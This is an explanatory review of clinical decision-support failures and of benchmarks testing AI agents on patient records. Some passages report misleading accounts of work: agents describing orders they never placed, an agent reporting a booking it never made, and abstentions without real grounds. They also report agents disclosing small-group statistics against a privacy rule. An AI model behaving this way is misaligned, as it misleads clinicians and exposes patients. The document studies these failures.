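The case of the lead test shows how hard it can be to reconstruct an undocumented change. Someone had added two conditions to the rule, one on the child's sex and one on smoking status, and left both blank, so no child met them. The manual change log had no entry for this rule since 2006. The EHR also kept an automatic log, but a software fault had made it unreliable, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to see what the rule had looked like. They never established why someone had edited it, but their best guess is that an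 employee had meant to change a different rule.

In the aspirin case, the rule relied on an outside service for the list of drugs that prevent clotting in this way. After a restart, the service began returning an empty list. The rule could not distinguish this error from a patient taking none of the drugs.

Wright and colleagues surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of a hospital's clinical software, to find out whether other hospitals had similar problems. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one decision support failure, and 18 named changes to codes or data fields as a cause. The survey went to a professional mailing list, and people with a failure to report may have been more inclined to answer, so these figures can't be used to estimate the failure rate for hospitals in general. They do make it unlikely that Brigham was a special case. In *Clinical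 decision support alert malfunctions*, Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018) later found the same patterns, including updates to code sets, across organisations and EHR systems.

### A translation between two code lists

GP practices in England use a calculator called QRISK2 to estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. A high score is a reason to offer treatment such as a statin. ClinRisk makes the calculator, and another company, TPP, built it into SystmOne, an EHR for GPs. QRISK2 used a code list called Read 2, while SystmOne used a later relative, CTV3, so somebody had to map one to the other.

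Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports that some codes were missing from the QRisk2 calculator before it went into SystmOne, and that the mapping from Read 2 to CTV3 introduced further errors. Some scores came out too low because codes for conditions that raise the risk were missing from the translated list, and others came out too high because the list included unrelated codes. TPP identified the error in April 2016, disabled the calculator in May and had it working again in June. By then 260,000 to 270,000 patients at about 2,600 practices had potentially wrong scores, some from as far back as 2009.

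The effect of an error depended on how close a patient's score was to the treatment threshold. If the threshold is 10%, a patient whose score drops from 11% to 9% may miss out on a statin, but a drop from 25% to 23% changes nothing. TPP said that most errors were small and that only a "handful" of patients had crossed a threshold. The UK medicines regulator, which published its findings in June 2016, also judged the overall risk to be low (MHRA, 2016). Both assessments came before GPs had reviewed the records, and TPP had an obvious interest in the result, but small errors are plausible in a score with many inputs.

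The clean-up took far longer than the repair because the corrected calculator did not change scores already in patients' records. Some patients had moved to practices with different software and taken their wrong scores with them, so the national health IT body had to contact those practices separately. NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) set up a programme, running until October 2017, in which practices reviewed each affected patient's record and called in those who needed a new assessment. TPP paid £6.50 per patient, which would come to about £1.75 million for 270,000 patients.

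### Correct codes in a list that is too broad

*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson et al., 2022) describes nine decision support failures that involved a drug's route, the way it enters the body. For example, cyclosporine capsules prevent the rejection of a transplanted organ, and patients who take them need regular blood tests. Cyclosporine eye drops treat dry eyes and hardly reach the bloodstream. RxNorm has separate codes for the two (835923 and 351291), but it assigns drugs to classes by ingredient, and the ingredient has no route. A value set built from ingredients therefore includes the eye drops as well as the capsules.

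| The patient has | The software concluded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes | Already on a drug to stop smoking | No suggestion of treatment for a smoker |
| Timolol eye drops for glaucoma | Already on a beta-blocker | No suggestion of one for a heart patient |
| Minoxidil for hair loss | On a drug for high blood pressure | Wrong candidate for a clinical trial |
| Steroid injection into a joint | On long-term steroids | Wrong priority for COVID-19 vaccination |
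| Cyclosporine eye drops | Needs blood tests | False reminder |
| Steroid cream, plus a new steroid tablet | Duplicate treatment | False warning |
| Blood thinner by mouth, plus another by injection | No duplicate, as the routes differ | No warning |
| Antibiotic eye drops | At risk of a heart rhythm problem | False warning |
| Anaesthetic on the skin | At risk from too much anaesthetic | False warning |

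Unlike in the other cases, the hospital's software in the blood thinner case took the route into account and ignored duplicates with different routes. This is sensible for an antifungal shampoo and an antifungal tablet, but two blood thinners can cause bleeding however they enter the body. No single instruction about routes, whether written into a rule or given to an AI agent, would have been right in all nine cases.

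Users' comments exposed three of the false alarms. One doctor typed "cyclosporine is eye drops!" into the box for overriding the reminder. The varenicline fault produced no alarm, so users had nothing to report. One of the researchers found it after he saw a Facebook advertisement for the nasal spray and checked his hospital's value sets. The affected value set had been correct when it was built, but the spray was approved in 2021, entered the drug database, and was added to the value set automatically because of its ingredient.

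The researchers describe repairs that mostly restricted the lists to forms of the drug that act on the whole body. They do not say how many patients each fault affected or how long it lasted, though the timolol fault occurred at several organisations.

### One tablet becomes 38½

*Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (The Hospitalist, 2016) describes a dosing error at the University of California's children's hospital in San Francisco. In July 2013, a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease went into the hospital for a routine colonoscopy and was supposed to take one dose of Septra, a common antibiotic, that evening. His doctor meant to order 160 milligrams, which is one tablet. But the order screen was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so the software multiplied 160 by the boy's weight, about 38.5 kilograms, and the order came to 38½ tablets.

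Several later steps could have stopped the overdose. The software produced warnings, but doctors and pharmacists see so many that they learn to ignore them, a theme of *The Overdose* (2015), a series by Wachter, a senior physician at the same university. A pharmacy robot then packed the tablets. A human pharmacist or technician would almost certainly have noticed something wrong, according to the technology blog Rough Type, which quotes Wachter's account. According to GBH's *When technology and patient care collide* (2016), the nurse thought the dose was large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. She scanned the barcode instead, and the screen confirmed the dose. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, and gave him the tablets.

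Soon after midnight the patient felt numbness and tingling all over his body, and he nearly died before recovering. The barcode check had worked as designed, because it compares the tablets with the order and the two matched.

### Why the faults lasted so long

In each of these cases the data was well formed, so a check for missing or malformed entries would have passed it. The VA repository held real drug numbers, 7099 was the correct code for amiodarone, and 160 milligrams per kilogram is a valid way to write a dose.

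How long a fault lasted depended mostly on whether it showed users something they could object to. At Brigham, the two faults that caused extra alerts lasted for days or weeks, and the two that suppressed alerts lasted for years. The VA error could cause extra alerts or suppress them, and it was discovered only because of a false warning. A QRISK2 score that is two points too low looks like any other score, and some of those errors may have lasted seven years. The overdose is an exception, since people and software both raised doubts within hours but the order still went through.

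Most of these faults were also systematic, so a second check may not catch them. Suppose a clerk misreads one prescription in a hundred at random, making about ten errors among 1,000 patients. A second clerk who checks the work independently and misses one error in a hundred will catch nearly all of them. But a mapping error recurs for every patient with that code, and a second check that uses the same mapping will miss it every time. The overdose began with one person's slip, so it was not systematic in this sense, but the barcode scan also failed because it relied on the order it should have checked.

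Once someone finds a systematic error, one correction fixes it for all future patients, and a search for the code can identify those already affected. TPP could send practices lists of the patients with wrong scores. The VA could count the patients with wrong drug numbers, but it had no such search for the other faults and had to treat everyone as at risk.

### What carries over to AI agents

An agent that reads the same data inherits the same errors. If an agent had queried the VA repository in 2022, it might have received a valid number for the wrong drug, and a repeated query or a second agent would have received the same number. Agents can also treat an empty result as a fact about the patient, as Brigham's aspirin rule did and as the agent in FHIR-AgentBench did with the respiratory rate. A hospital that lists its local codes in an agent's instructions must also remember to update those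 instructions when the codes change. If the instructions still list amiodarone as 40 after its code becomes 7099, the agent will use the wrong code.

The main difference is that an agent has general medical knowledge. Brigham's rule could only compare 7099 with 40, while a language model given the word "amiodarone" next to the new code can infer that it is the same drug. It may also recognise that 38½ tablets is an absurd dose or that eye drops have little to do with a transplant. In the prednisone case, it might have flagged that a patient with adrenal insufficiency was on no steroid. But it would first have had to find the diagnosis, and one agent in PhysicianBench missed adrenal insufficiency because it searched for a shortened code.

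General knowledge is less useful when the wrong value is plausible. An agent would have no reason to question a slightly low QRISK2 score, or a wrong drug number that belongs to a drug many veterans take. Noticing a problem is also not enough. The nurse in San Francisco noticed one, but looked for confirmation in the system that had made the error and went ahead. An agent that treats the record as final would do the same.

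Another difference is that an agent may act on its own. The faulty software at the VA, at Brigham and in England gave warnings, reminders or scores, and a clinician decided what to do. (The law may well hold the clinician responsible even then, as Prictor (2022) argues for Australia in *Where Does Responsibility Lie*.) If a thyroid reminder fails to appear, the doctor might still remember the test. If an agent orders such tests itself and the doctor has come to rely on it, there may be nobody to remember a test that the agent misses.

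Errors by agents may also be harder to trace. A fixed rule treats identical data identically, which is why Wright and colleagues could estimate the number of missing reminders years later. A language model can interpret the same code correctly in one run and wrongly in the next, depending on the wording of the task or the other text in its input. This might affect fewer patients than a rule that is always wrong, but a search for the code would no longer show which ones. Someone would have to review what the agent did for each patient, including any notes it wrote, because wrong conclusions in notes remain after the code is fixed, as the QRISK2 scores did.

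## Tests of AI agents that query patient records

The software in these cases followed fixed rules. To find out whether AI agents make similar mistakes, researchers ask them questions about patient records and compare the replies with known answers. Agents get many of these questions wrong, usually without triggering an error message.

### How a test works

To build a test, researchers usually write a query in SQL, the standard language for searching databases, or have a language model write it. They run the query on real, de-identified patient records, and the result serves as the correct answer. They then turn the query into a question in ordinary English. The agent gets the question, a description of the database and a tool for running its own queries, but not the original query. It can inspect the results, correct itself and try again, with a limit of 20 to 50 rounds in the larger tests.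 A program or a second language model marks the final answer.

One such question is about patient 10000032's lowest haematocrit (the share of blood volume made up of red cells) during the second hospital stay. The agent has to find the patient's stays, put them in order, pick the second, work out which code this database uses for haematocrit, and take the lowest result. A mistake at any step can produce a wrong number.

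The tests described here all use MIMIC-IV, a research copy of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The full version has about 365,000 patients, 31 tables and more than 500 million records. A free demonstration version has 100 patients.

### Looking in the wrong place

FHIR-AgentBench, the source of the respiratory-rate error described earlier, has 2,931 questions, each about one patient in the demonstration data. Lee and colleagues first tried giving the model the whole record. This failed because an average record in FHIR format is about 3 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so an agent has to search the record. With the model o4-mini, an agent that could search repeatedly answered 20% of the questions correctly, and one that could also write code answered 50%, the best result. Three other models scored between 44% and 47% in the same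 set-up. All of them could hold only 32,000 tokens at a time.

Many errors occurred because the agent searched a plausible part of the database, but the data was stored elsewhere. For example, when asked how many times a patient had had output from an ostomy (a surgical opening for waste), the agent searched the patient's procedures and answered 0. The correct answer was 68. The database stores these measurements among the observations, under the local code 226582.

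In another case, the agent had to count a patient's prescriptions for famotidine, a drug that reduces stomach acid, during the last hospital stay. It fetched all 77 of the patient's prescriptions and again answered 0, although there was one. In simplified form, the prescription looked like this:

```
MedicationRequest
  patient:     XXX
  medication:  see Medication/A1

Medication/A1
  name:        Famotidine
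```

The agent looked for the drug's name inside the prescription and never followed the link. Medication questions were hard in general. In the best single-search set-up, o4-mini answered 10% of them correctly.

When searching for laboratory results, agents often filtered on a test's display name instead of its code, so they found only some of the results or the wrong ones. The agent that made the respiratory-rate error relied on a standard code, but the data had a readable name with a local code. An instruction to search by code would have prevented the laboratory errors but caused the respiratory-rate error. Looking at a few of the hospital's own records before searching would help in both cases.

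An empty result is not a reliable sign that a query went wrong. FHIR-AgentBench deliberately keeps questions whose correct answer is empty, and they make up about 24% of its questions.

### Words that do not match the database

Clinicians often use a drug's brand name where the database has its chemical name. Lee, Chay and colleagues (2025), in *From Conversation to Query Execution*, built EHR-ChatQA to test how agents handle such mismatches. It has 366 tasks across MIMIC-IV and eICU, a database from intensive-care units at several US hospitals. The agent talks with a simulated user, a second language model that begins with a vague question and uses everyday terms. It might ask about Lopressor when the database lists metoprolol tartrate.

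In most of the tasks, the user adds conditions one at a time, and o4-mini succeeded in 81.3% of attempts. In 80 harder tasks, the user changes the request depending on what the agent finds, perhaps asking for the generic drug when a search for the brand name returns nothing. On these harder tasks, o4-mini was still the best of seven models but succeeded in only 35.8% of attempts.

The researchers read the transcripts of tasks that o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash had failed in all five attempts. In 51.9% of these failures, the agent had not found all the database entries that matched the user's term. For example, it might search for warfarin, a blood thinner, and miss entries under the brand name Coumadin, or search for white blood cells and miss "leukocytes". The agents had tools for searching by spelling and by similarity of meaning, and most could probably have explained what Coumadin is, but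 they stopped searching too early. An incomplete match may be more dangerous than no match, because a count of warfarin patients that omits everyone on Coumadin still looks plausible.

The two databases also store prescriptions differently. MIMIC-IV has separate columns for the drug, dose and unit, while eICU combines them in one field, as in "clopidogrel bisulfate 75 mg po tabs". A search for exactly "clopidogrel" therefore works in MIMIC-IV but finds nothing in eICU.

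### Diagnosis codes without the dot

A single character can have the same effect. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) created about 52,000 tasks on the full MIMIC-IV database for *EHR-Complex*, 3,915 of them for testing and the rest for training. Many involve diagnosis codes, which have a dot in medical texts. The code for uncomplicated type 2 diabetes in ICD-9, the older edition of the diagnosis list, is 250.00, but MIMIC-IV stores it as 25000.

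```
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT subject_id)
FROM   diagnoses_icd
WHERE  icd_code = '250.00'

Result: 0
```

The database returns no error, because the query is valid. It matches only patients whose code is exactly the text "250.00", and there are none. A count of zero diabetics among 365,000 hospital patients should look suspicious, and an agent that printed a few rows of the table would see how the codes are formatted. But if the question is whether one particular patient has diabetes, an answer of "no" would not look suspicious.

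Even with the dot removed, a search can miss patients, because MIMIC-IV contains codes from both ICD-9 and ICD-10, which US hospitals adopted in 2015. A complete search for diabetes needs codes from each edition. In one EHR-Complex task, the agent had to rank the routes by which patients with ileus, in which the bowel stops moving, had entered the hospital. It found codes from both editions, including 5601 for paralytic ileus in ICD-9, but searched for only three ICD-10 codes. It ranked transfers from other hospitals first, when the emergency room should have been first.

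### Queries that run but answer another question

Qwen3.5-397B scored highest of the 12 models in the main EHR-Complex comparison, averaging 62.3% across 12 categories of question. It answered 60% of all the questions correctly. The researchers ran GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro separately to find questions worth checking by hand, and these models scored 65% and 63%.

These averages combine questions about one patient with questions about many, and the models scored much lower on questions about many. GPT-5.4 averaged 85% on questions about one patient and 45% on questions about many. The open-weight model Kimi-K2.5 averaged 85% and 40%, and the older GPT-4.1 averaged 69% and 25%.

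To answer a question about many patients, an agent repeats the same steps for each one, so a slight misreading can change who belongs to the group. One task was to count the patients who had a certain bowel condition and a kidney test in their first hospital stay, and a microbiology test in their second. The agent used each patient's first stay that met the criteria, even if it was the patient's fifth stay overall. It counted 771 patients instead of 250. In another task, the agent took "a subsequent admission" to mean a return within 30 days, a common definition in hospital statistics but not part of the question. It found 3 patients instead of 14, and its list of insurers omitted Medicare, one of the two most common in the correct answer.

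Qiao and colleagues analysed 3,814 failed attempts by Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-4.1. People read more than 50 failures per model to define categories of failure, and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the rest. Most failures fell into three of these categories.

Kimi-K2.5 failed most often by misunderstanding the request (37.9% of its failures). For example, when asked about the "care units" that patients were last in, an agent took the term to mean intensive care, so it searched only the intensive-care table and left out every general ward.

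GPT-4.1's most common error was to understand the request but write faulty query logic (41.1%). In one case, an agent had to list the most common diagnoses among patients who had had a certain laboratory test. It counted every combination of a test result and a diagnosis, so a patient with 40 results was counted 40 times for each diagnosis. Very ill patients have the most tests, which probably explains why acute respiratory failure and acidosis appeared on the agent's list. The correct list instead included history of smoking and a second code for high blood pressure.

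Not finding the right medical codes was the second most common type of failure for both models, at 28.6% for Kimi-K2.5 and 32.1% for GPT-4.1. The missing ICD-9 codes for ileus are an example.

A common argument for agents is that they can learn from the database's responses, as they can when a query has a syntax error or names a column that does not exist. But the database reports no error when "care unit" in the question becomes "intensive-care unit" in the query. Qiao and colleagues point out that the database can return clean output even when a concept, code, link between tables or time condition no longer matches its intended meaning. Because the result has the right form, nothing prompts the agent to revise the query.

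Even an unexpected result may not lead an agent to correct a mistaken assumption. One question identified a patient's first stay by the diagnosis code 496. The agent assumed that 496 was the number of an intensive-care stay, found no such stay, and kept trying variations until it had used up its 50 rounds.

Some failures are not clearly the agent's fault. One task specified a single asthma code and the drug acetaminophen. The agent included related asthma codes and any drug name containing "acetaminophen", and counted 33 patients where the answer key had 15. A doctor who wanted to know about asthma patients might have preferred the wider search. To see how many questions were faulty, two reviewers examined 500 of the 954 that GPT-5.4 (in two settings), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had all failed. They judged 95% valid. They agreed on 93%, but because both accepted nearly every question,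 they would have agreed on about 91% by chance. The answer key may therefore contain more disputable answers than the 95% suggests, though hardly enough to explain a drop of 40 points.

### Questions the record cannot answer

All of these questions assume that the record holds what the user wants to know, or at least that a count of zero would be informative. Clinicians also ask questions that rest on a mistaken premise, and the safe response is abstention, which means declining to answer and explaining why. Qiao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *EHR-RobustGym*, tested this with pairs of questions that differ in one condition. The test set has 1,008 pairs. One pair goes, in shortened form:

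- The first insulin entry in this patient's medication record was marked as administered. What was the dose?
- The second insulin entry in this patient's medication record was marked as administered. What was the dose?

The answer to the first question is 2 units, but the second question has no answer because the second entry reads "Not Given per Sliding Scale", meaning the patient's blood sugar did not require a dose. GPT-5.4 retrieved all ten insulin entries in the right order, but skipped the second and reported 2 units, the dose in the third.

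An agent handles an unsupported question correctly only if it leaves the answer empty and has found evidence that something is missing. On average, seven models handled 62.2% of the supported questions and 37.9% of the unsupported ones correctly. The table lists these results alongside the same models' EHR-Complex scores, which are averages over six subject areas.

| Model | EHR-Complex, one patient | EHR-Complex, many patients | EHR-RobustGym, supported | EHR-RobustGym, unsupported |
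|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 41% | 83.4% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85% | 45% | 78.3% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 38% | 74.6% | 53.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 85% | 40% | 82.4% | 37.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 25% | 37.7% | 28.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 18% | 62.5% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 76% | 31% | 16.7% | 5.6% |

The scores reflect the test set-up as much as the models. Qwen3-235B did well on single patients in EHR-Complex but failed almost every task in EHR-RobustGym, where agents had 20 rounds instead of 50 and could write only short replies. The researchers also switched off the reasoning mode of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi-K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, so those four might do better in normal use. The lack of reasoning mode cannot fully explain weak abstention, since DeepSeek-V3.2 came close to GPT-5.4 without it.

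Models failed on unsupported questions for different reasons. Kimi-K2.5 abstained on only 37% of them, but almost always had evidence for abstaining when it did. GPT-4.1 abstained on 80.6%, the highest rate of the seven models, but had found a valid reason in only about a third of those cases, so its abstention rate alone would make it look more careful than it was.

All seven models did worst when the record contained each piece of information in a question, but not in the relationship the question described. For example, a question might ask for the first insulin dose after a patient's potassium first exceeded 6.0, when the record has an insulin dose at 9:00 and a potassium result above 6.0 at 10:00. An agent that reports the 9:00 dose is wrong because that dose came before the potassium result. GPT-5.4 handled 43.2% of such questions correctly, compared with 58.3% when a whole record was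 missing and 65.8% when a value was missing or contradicted the question.

Almost none of these failures involved a technical fault. GPT-5.4 failed on 44.2% of the unsupported questions, including 42.4% where none of its queries produced an error. This supports the finding from EHR-Complex that a successful query is little evidence that the answer is right.

Some of the failures are less serious than the scores make them appear. One question asked for the earliest potassium result from a patient's first hospital stay, which it wrongly described as including a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The diagnosis was from the second stay. GPT-5.4's explanation included this correction, but its answer was the second stay's potassium result, 4.3. A doctor could catch the problem by reading the explanation, but a program that took only the number, or another agent calculating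 a dose from it, would miss it.

In about a quarter of the unsupported questions, the data exists but the agent must not reveal it. The instructions told agents to report a statistic only if at least five patients or hospital stays qualified, since figures about very small groups can identify people. When between one and four qualified, the agent had to withhold both the result and the exact count. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best, handling 51.5% of these questions correctly. GPT-5.4 scored 21.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 4.6% and Kimi-K2.5 scored 2.3%. An agent could also fail by miscounting the group, so these scores don't measure disclosure alone, but they are poor for a privacy rule that was in every agent's instructions. Without these questions, the average score on unsupported questions would be about 45% instead of 37.9%, still well below the 62.2% for supported ones.

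### Different answers to the same question

Some agent errors, unlike mapping errors, occur on one attempt at a task but not on another. GPT-5.4 solved 82.4% of the EHR-RobustGym questions at least once in four attempts, but only 44.5% all four times. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 83.9% and 58.3%. In EHR-ChatQA, o4-mini solved 96.5% of the simpler tasks at least once in five attempts and 57.7% every time. For the harder tasks, the figures were 66.2% and 7.5%.

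The variation in EHR-ChatQA came from the simulated user, who phrased things differently each time. When the agent failed a task in some attempts but not others, it had usually lost track of a condition the user had set earlier. For example, a user who had asked about patients with diabetes might follow up with "And what about their age, specifically over 65?", and the agent would search all patients instead of only those with diabetes.

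A hospital could run each question several times and distrust any answer that changes. How many errors this would catch depends on whether they are random. If o4-mini had an independent 81.3% chance of success on each attempt, it would solve about 36% of the simpler tasks five times in a row. It solved 57.7% five times in a row, so its errors were concentrated in certain tasks. Repetition would expose many unstable answers, but not the errors an agent makes every time. Half of the consistent failures that Lee and colleagues examined came from terms that did not match the database.

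### How clinicians phrase their questions

Apart from EHR-ChatQA, these tests use questions that state every search condition. People who use such systems at work ask less precise questions. In *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) had 14 physicians query the demonstration version of MIMIC-IV through an agent based on GPT-5.4. They also analysed conversations from two pilot studies, for a total of 21 health professionals.

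The agent asked for clarification after 40 of the 161 questions that participants wrote freely (24.8%), but after only 1 of the 56 questions that the researchers had written in advance (1.8%). Benchmark questions resemble the prewritten ones, so the scores above leave out the need for clarification, which could arise in about a quarter of real questions.

The agent asked for clarification in 42 exchanges. The most common reason, in 15 of them, was that the question did not define which patients to include. Another 10 concerned how to define a measure, and 8 how to group the results. Only 2 were about which of several data sources to use, although a poorly documented system might be expected to raise that question often. The researchers classify 27 of the 42 (64.3%) as needing knowledge of medicine or of the EHR, so better wording alone would not have been enough. One reply from the user resolved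 36 of the exchanges.

The physicians also tried a version that asked no questions, but guessed what they meant and explained the guess. Ten of the 14 trusted the conversational version's answers more, and none trusted them less. But some participants complained of too many clarifying questions, and two preferred the simpler version for quick, well-defined requests.

The agent sought clarification 24.8% of the time, but it may have needed to do so more or less often. An agent that assumes "care unit" means intensive care won't notice the ambiguity or ask about it. The study measured trust and ease of use but did not report whether clarification made the answers more accurate. Users can also clarify only what they know. A cardiologist can say which patients to include, but may not know which of three local codes holds the potassium results from the new analyser.

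### The limits of testing on MIMIC-IV

The newest models with scores in these tests are GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. FHIR-AgentBench and EHR-ChatQA tested older ones, such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. EHR-RobustGym used GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 to write training examples but did not report their scores. Newer models will probably do better on the same questions, and training on such questions also helps, so these percentages are not a reliable guide to the error rates of the agents hospitals are buying now.

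The choice of database, by contrast, tends to make these tests easier than work on a poorly documented system. MIMIC-IV comes from one hospital system, and researchers have cleaned and documented it for outside use. An agent can look up readable labels for its local codes, whereas a code such as HHA224 in a poorly documented system may have no label. MIMIC-IV is also so widely used that models have memorised its structure. EHR-ChatQA and EHR-RobustGym rename the tables and columns so that models can't rely on this memory, but at least in EHR-RobustGym the new names are clearer than the old. For example, "labevents" became "labresults", and patient numbers now have the same column name everywhere.

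The tests also gave agents help where a question would otherwise have been unfair. FHIR-AgentBench told them, when necessary, that the database lists "SpO2" as "oxygen saturation pulse oximetry", and EHR-ChatQA gave them rules for writing queries on each database. A poorly documented hospital system lacks notes of this kind, so the same agents would probably do worse there.

The tests also cover only structured data. In a hospital, an agent might find the missing explanation in a free-text note, or find a note that contradicts the codes.

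A comparable test for an undocumented system would be hard to build, because somebody has to write the answer key. If nobody at the hospital can say which code holds the potassium results, the researchers cannot write a correct query either. They would first have to interview the laboratory staff and document at least the parts of the system that the test covers.

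## Tests of AI agents that place orders and change records

An agent that misreads a record while answering a question gives one person a wrong answer, but if it makes the same mistake while placing an order or changing a record, the error enters the record and other people act on it. A pharmacist prepares the drug, a nurse gives it, and somebody draws blood for the follow-up test. Cancelling the order can't undo a dose that has already been given. Anyone who opens the chart a month later, perhaps another agent, will read the entry as a fact about the patient.

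### Short tasks with the codes supplied

Physicians wrote the 300 tasks in MedAgentBench, the Stanford test that includes the potassium task described earlier. The tasks fall into ten types, with 30 of each. Five types only require the agent to look up or calculate something. The other five may require it to change the record by entering a blood pressure reading, requesting a referral or, if a condition is met, ordering magnesium, potassium or a repeat HbA1c test.

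Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025) lists the original results for 12 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 scored highest at 69.67%, followed by GPT-4o at 64%, and the weakest model scored 4%. These figures date from early 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest.

Chen, Postelnik and colleagues, in *MedAgentBench v2*, raised the success rate from 70% to 91% with GPT-4.1, largely by changing the software around the model. The original agent had to write every web request itself and often got the syntax wrong. The new one has a ready-made tool for each kind of search and order, a calculator, and an instruction to restate the task and its conditions before acting. The 70% came from a different model, so the new software may not account for the whole improvement.

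Adding a memory raised the rate further, to 98%. After a failure, the model compared its answer with the expected one and wrote itself a short note to use on later tasks. This works well in a benchmark where the 30 tasks of one type differ mainly in the patient, but in a hospital somebody would have to supply the expected answers.

One of these notes could cause trouble in a poorly documented system. The task was to order a new HbA1c test if the last result was more than a year old, and the instruction did not cover patients with no result at all. The agent ordered the test for only some of them. After a failure, its note was to treat a missing result as an old one and order the test. This rule is sensible for patients who have never had the test, but it leads to an unnecessary blood test for every patient whose result is stored under an unmapped local code.

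Chen and colleagues also wrote 300 new tasks, on which the agent succeeded 88.67% of the time. One task was to stop all drugs that can cause a certain heart rhythm problem. The agent cancelled one order for ondansetron, a nausea drug, but missed another that had no code and named the drug only in free text. The patient would have kept receiving ondansetron, while the cancelled order would have made it look as though the drug had been stopped.

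In another task, the agent failed to stop a duplicate order for heparin. It did not know that the benchmark's convention is to submit the drug again with the status "cancelled". On an ordinary FHIR server, a new submission would normally create a second entry and leave the original order active, so an agent that learned this convention could fail elsewhere.

Chen and colleagues think agents need to be more than 95% accurate for clinical use, which would still allow almost 50 failures in every 1,000 tasks. They recommend that agents only propose new orders and cancellations, and that physicians decide whether to accept them. They concede that their instructions are much more explicit than those doctors give at work. The new tasks, like those in the original benchmark, include the codes the agent needs.

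### Long tasks on a working server

PhysicianBench is closer to a doctor's work. Liu and colleagues took its 100 tasks from real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for written advice. The agent has to find the relevant data, decide what to do, place the orders and write the note. Each task has its own FHIR server, which stores the agent's orders so that a program can check them afterwards, for example by looking for a statin prescription in the right dose range.

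| Model | Solved in a single attempt | At least once in three attempts (estimate) | All three times (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 57.4% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 41.5% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 37.9% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 37.7% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 27.9% | 6% |
| Grok-4.20 | 5.3% | 9.7% | 1% |

GPT-5.5, the newest model in the comparison, dates from April 2026, so current models may do considerably better. The scoring is also strict, because an agent must pass every checkpoint in a task, and tasks have six or seven on average. An agent with an independent 90% chance of passing each checkpoint would complete only about half of the tasks.

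Across the 12 models, half of the failed checkpoints concerned clinical reasoning, 19% the orders, 18% the written note and 12% finding the data. Liu and colleagues looked more closely at GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and found few outright wrong conclusions. More often the agent left out something, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning.

Coding problems could still be serious despite the small share for finding data, because Liu and colleagues had converted the records to standard codes beforehand and the prescribing tool accepts a drug's name in plain text. An agent in a hospital with unmapped local codes would have neither advantage.

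The most common failure with orders was that the agent described the right order in its note but never placed it. This happened in the run, mentioned earlier, in which Claude Opus 4.6 searched for a shortened code for adrenal insufficiency. The agent's plan included an urgent referral to a cardiologist, but the agent never requested one. A doctor who read the plan would assume that the referral had been requested. The agent also got the diagnosis wrong. The full code, E27.40, means "unspecified", so it didn't show which form of the disease the patient had. She had the secondary form, in which the body still makes aldosterone, a hormone that controls salt balance. The agent decided on the primary form because of a high laboratory value and recommended fludrocortisone, which replaces aldosterone and can cause high blood pressure and low potassium in someone who doesn't need it.

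Other simulations have produced better results. A column by Mayo Clinic Platform describes MIRA, an agent that worked by itself on simulated versions of real cases. It diagnosed more accurately than physicians, and its treatment decisions followed guidelines and were safe with regard to medication. These results are compatible with the PhysicianBench scores, because an agent can make good clinical decisions and still handle the record carelessly. Liu and colleagues found comparable clinical reasoning in their two leading models, but Claude Opus 4.6 was more likely to contradict the chart. It described one patient as not taking an acid-reducing drug when the record listed pantoprazole. GPT-5.5 probably made fewer such errors partly because it searched more, averaging 42 tool calls per task against 25 for Claude Opus 4.6.

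### Orders that never reach the record

Unlike PhysicianBench, the original MedAgentBench never carries out a write action. Restarting its server takes about 90 seconds, so Jiang and colleagues chose to send the server only queries. When the agent submits an order, the software checks that the text is in a readable format and returns a message that the order succeeded. The grader then evaluates the transcript. Jiang and colleagues disclosed this in their paper, but the agent cannot detect that its order was never carried out.

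Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, tested what a real server would have done. They sent the same order to two addresses that agents had used in the benchmark:

```
POST /fhir/ServiceRequest    201 Created
POST /fhir/                  400 Bad Request
```

The server created the first order and rejected the second. In the benchmark, the agent gets a success message either way, so it has no reason to try again. This doesn't seem to inflate the scores, since none of the study's 251 passing runs used an address the server would reject. But the benchmark can't measure whether an agent recovers from a rejected order, which a hospital would want to know. It also can't show what happens when an agent repeats an order that already went through, because the first order never appears in the record.

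Mokssit and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem in *FHIR-AgentEval*, a set of 43 tasks on appointments and genetic testing. Their server carries out each write and can be reset, and a program checks both the agent's reply and the state of the server. An agent that reports an appointment it never booked would therefore fail. The researchers also gave agents a long-term memory, and the best version improved success on unfamiliar tasks by 9.1%. Agents with a memory were less likely to pick the wrong tool or confuse one type of record with another.

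### Same task, different orders

MedAgentBench gives each agent one attempt per task. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested whether an agent would place the same order again when given the same task. They took ten tasks from each of the five types that can involve writing to the record. They used two open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, at two temperatures. (Temperature controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of each next word.) Each model ran each task five times at each temperature, for a total of 1,000 runs.

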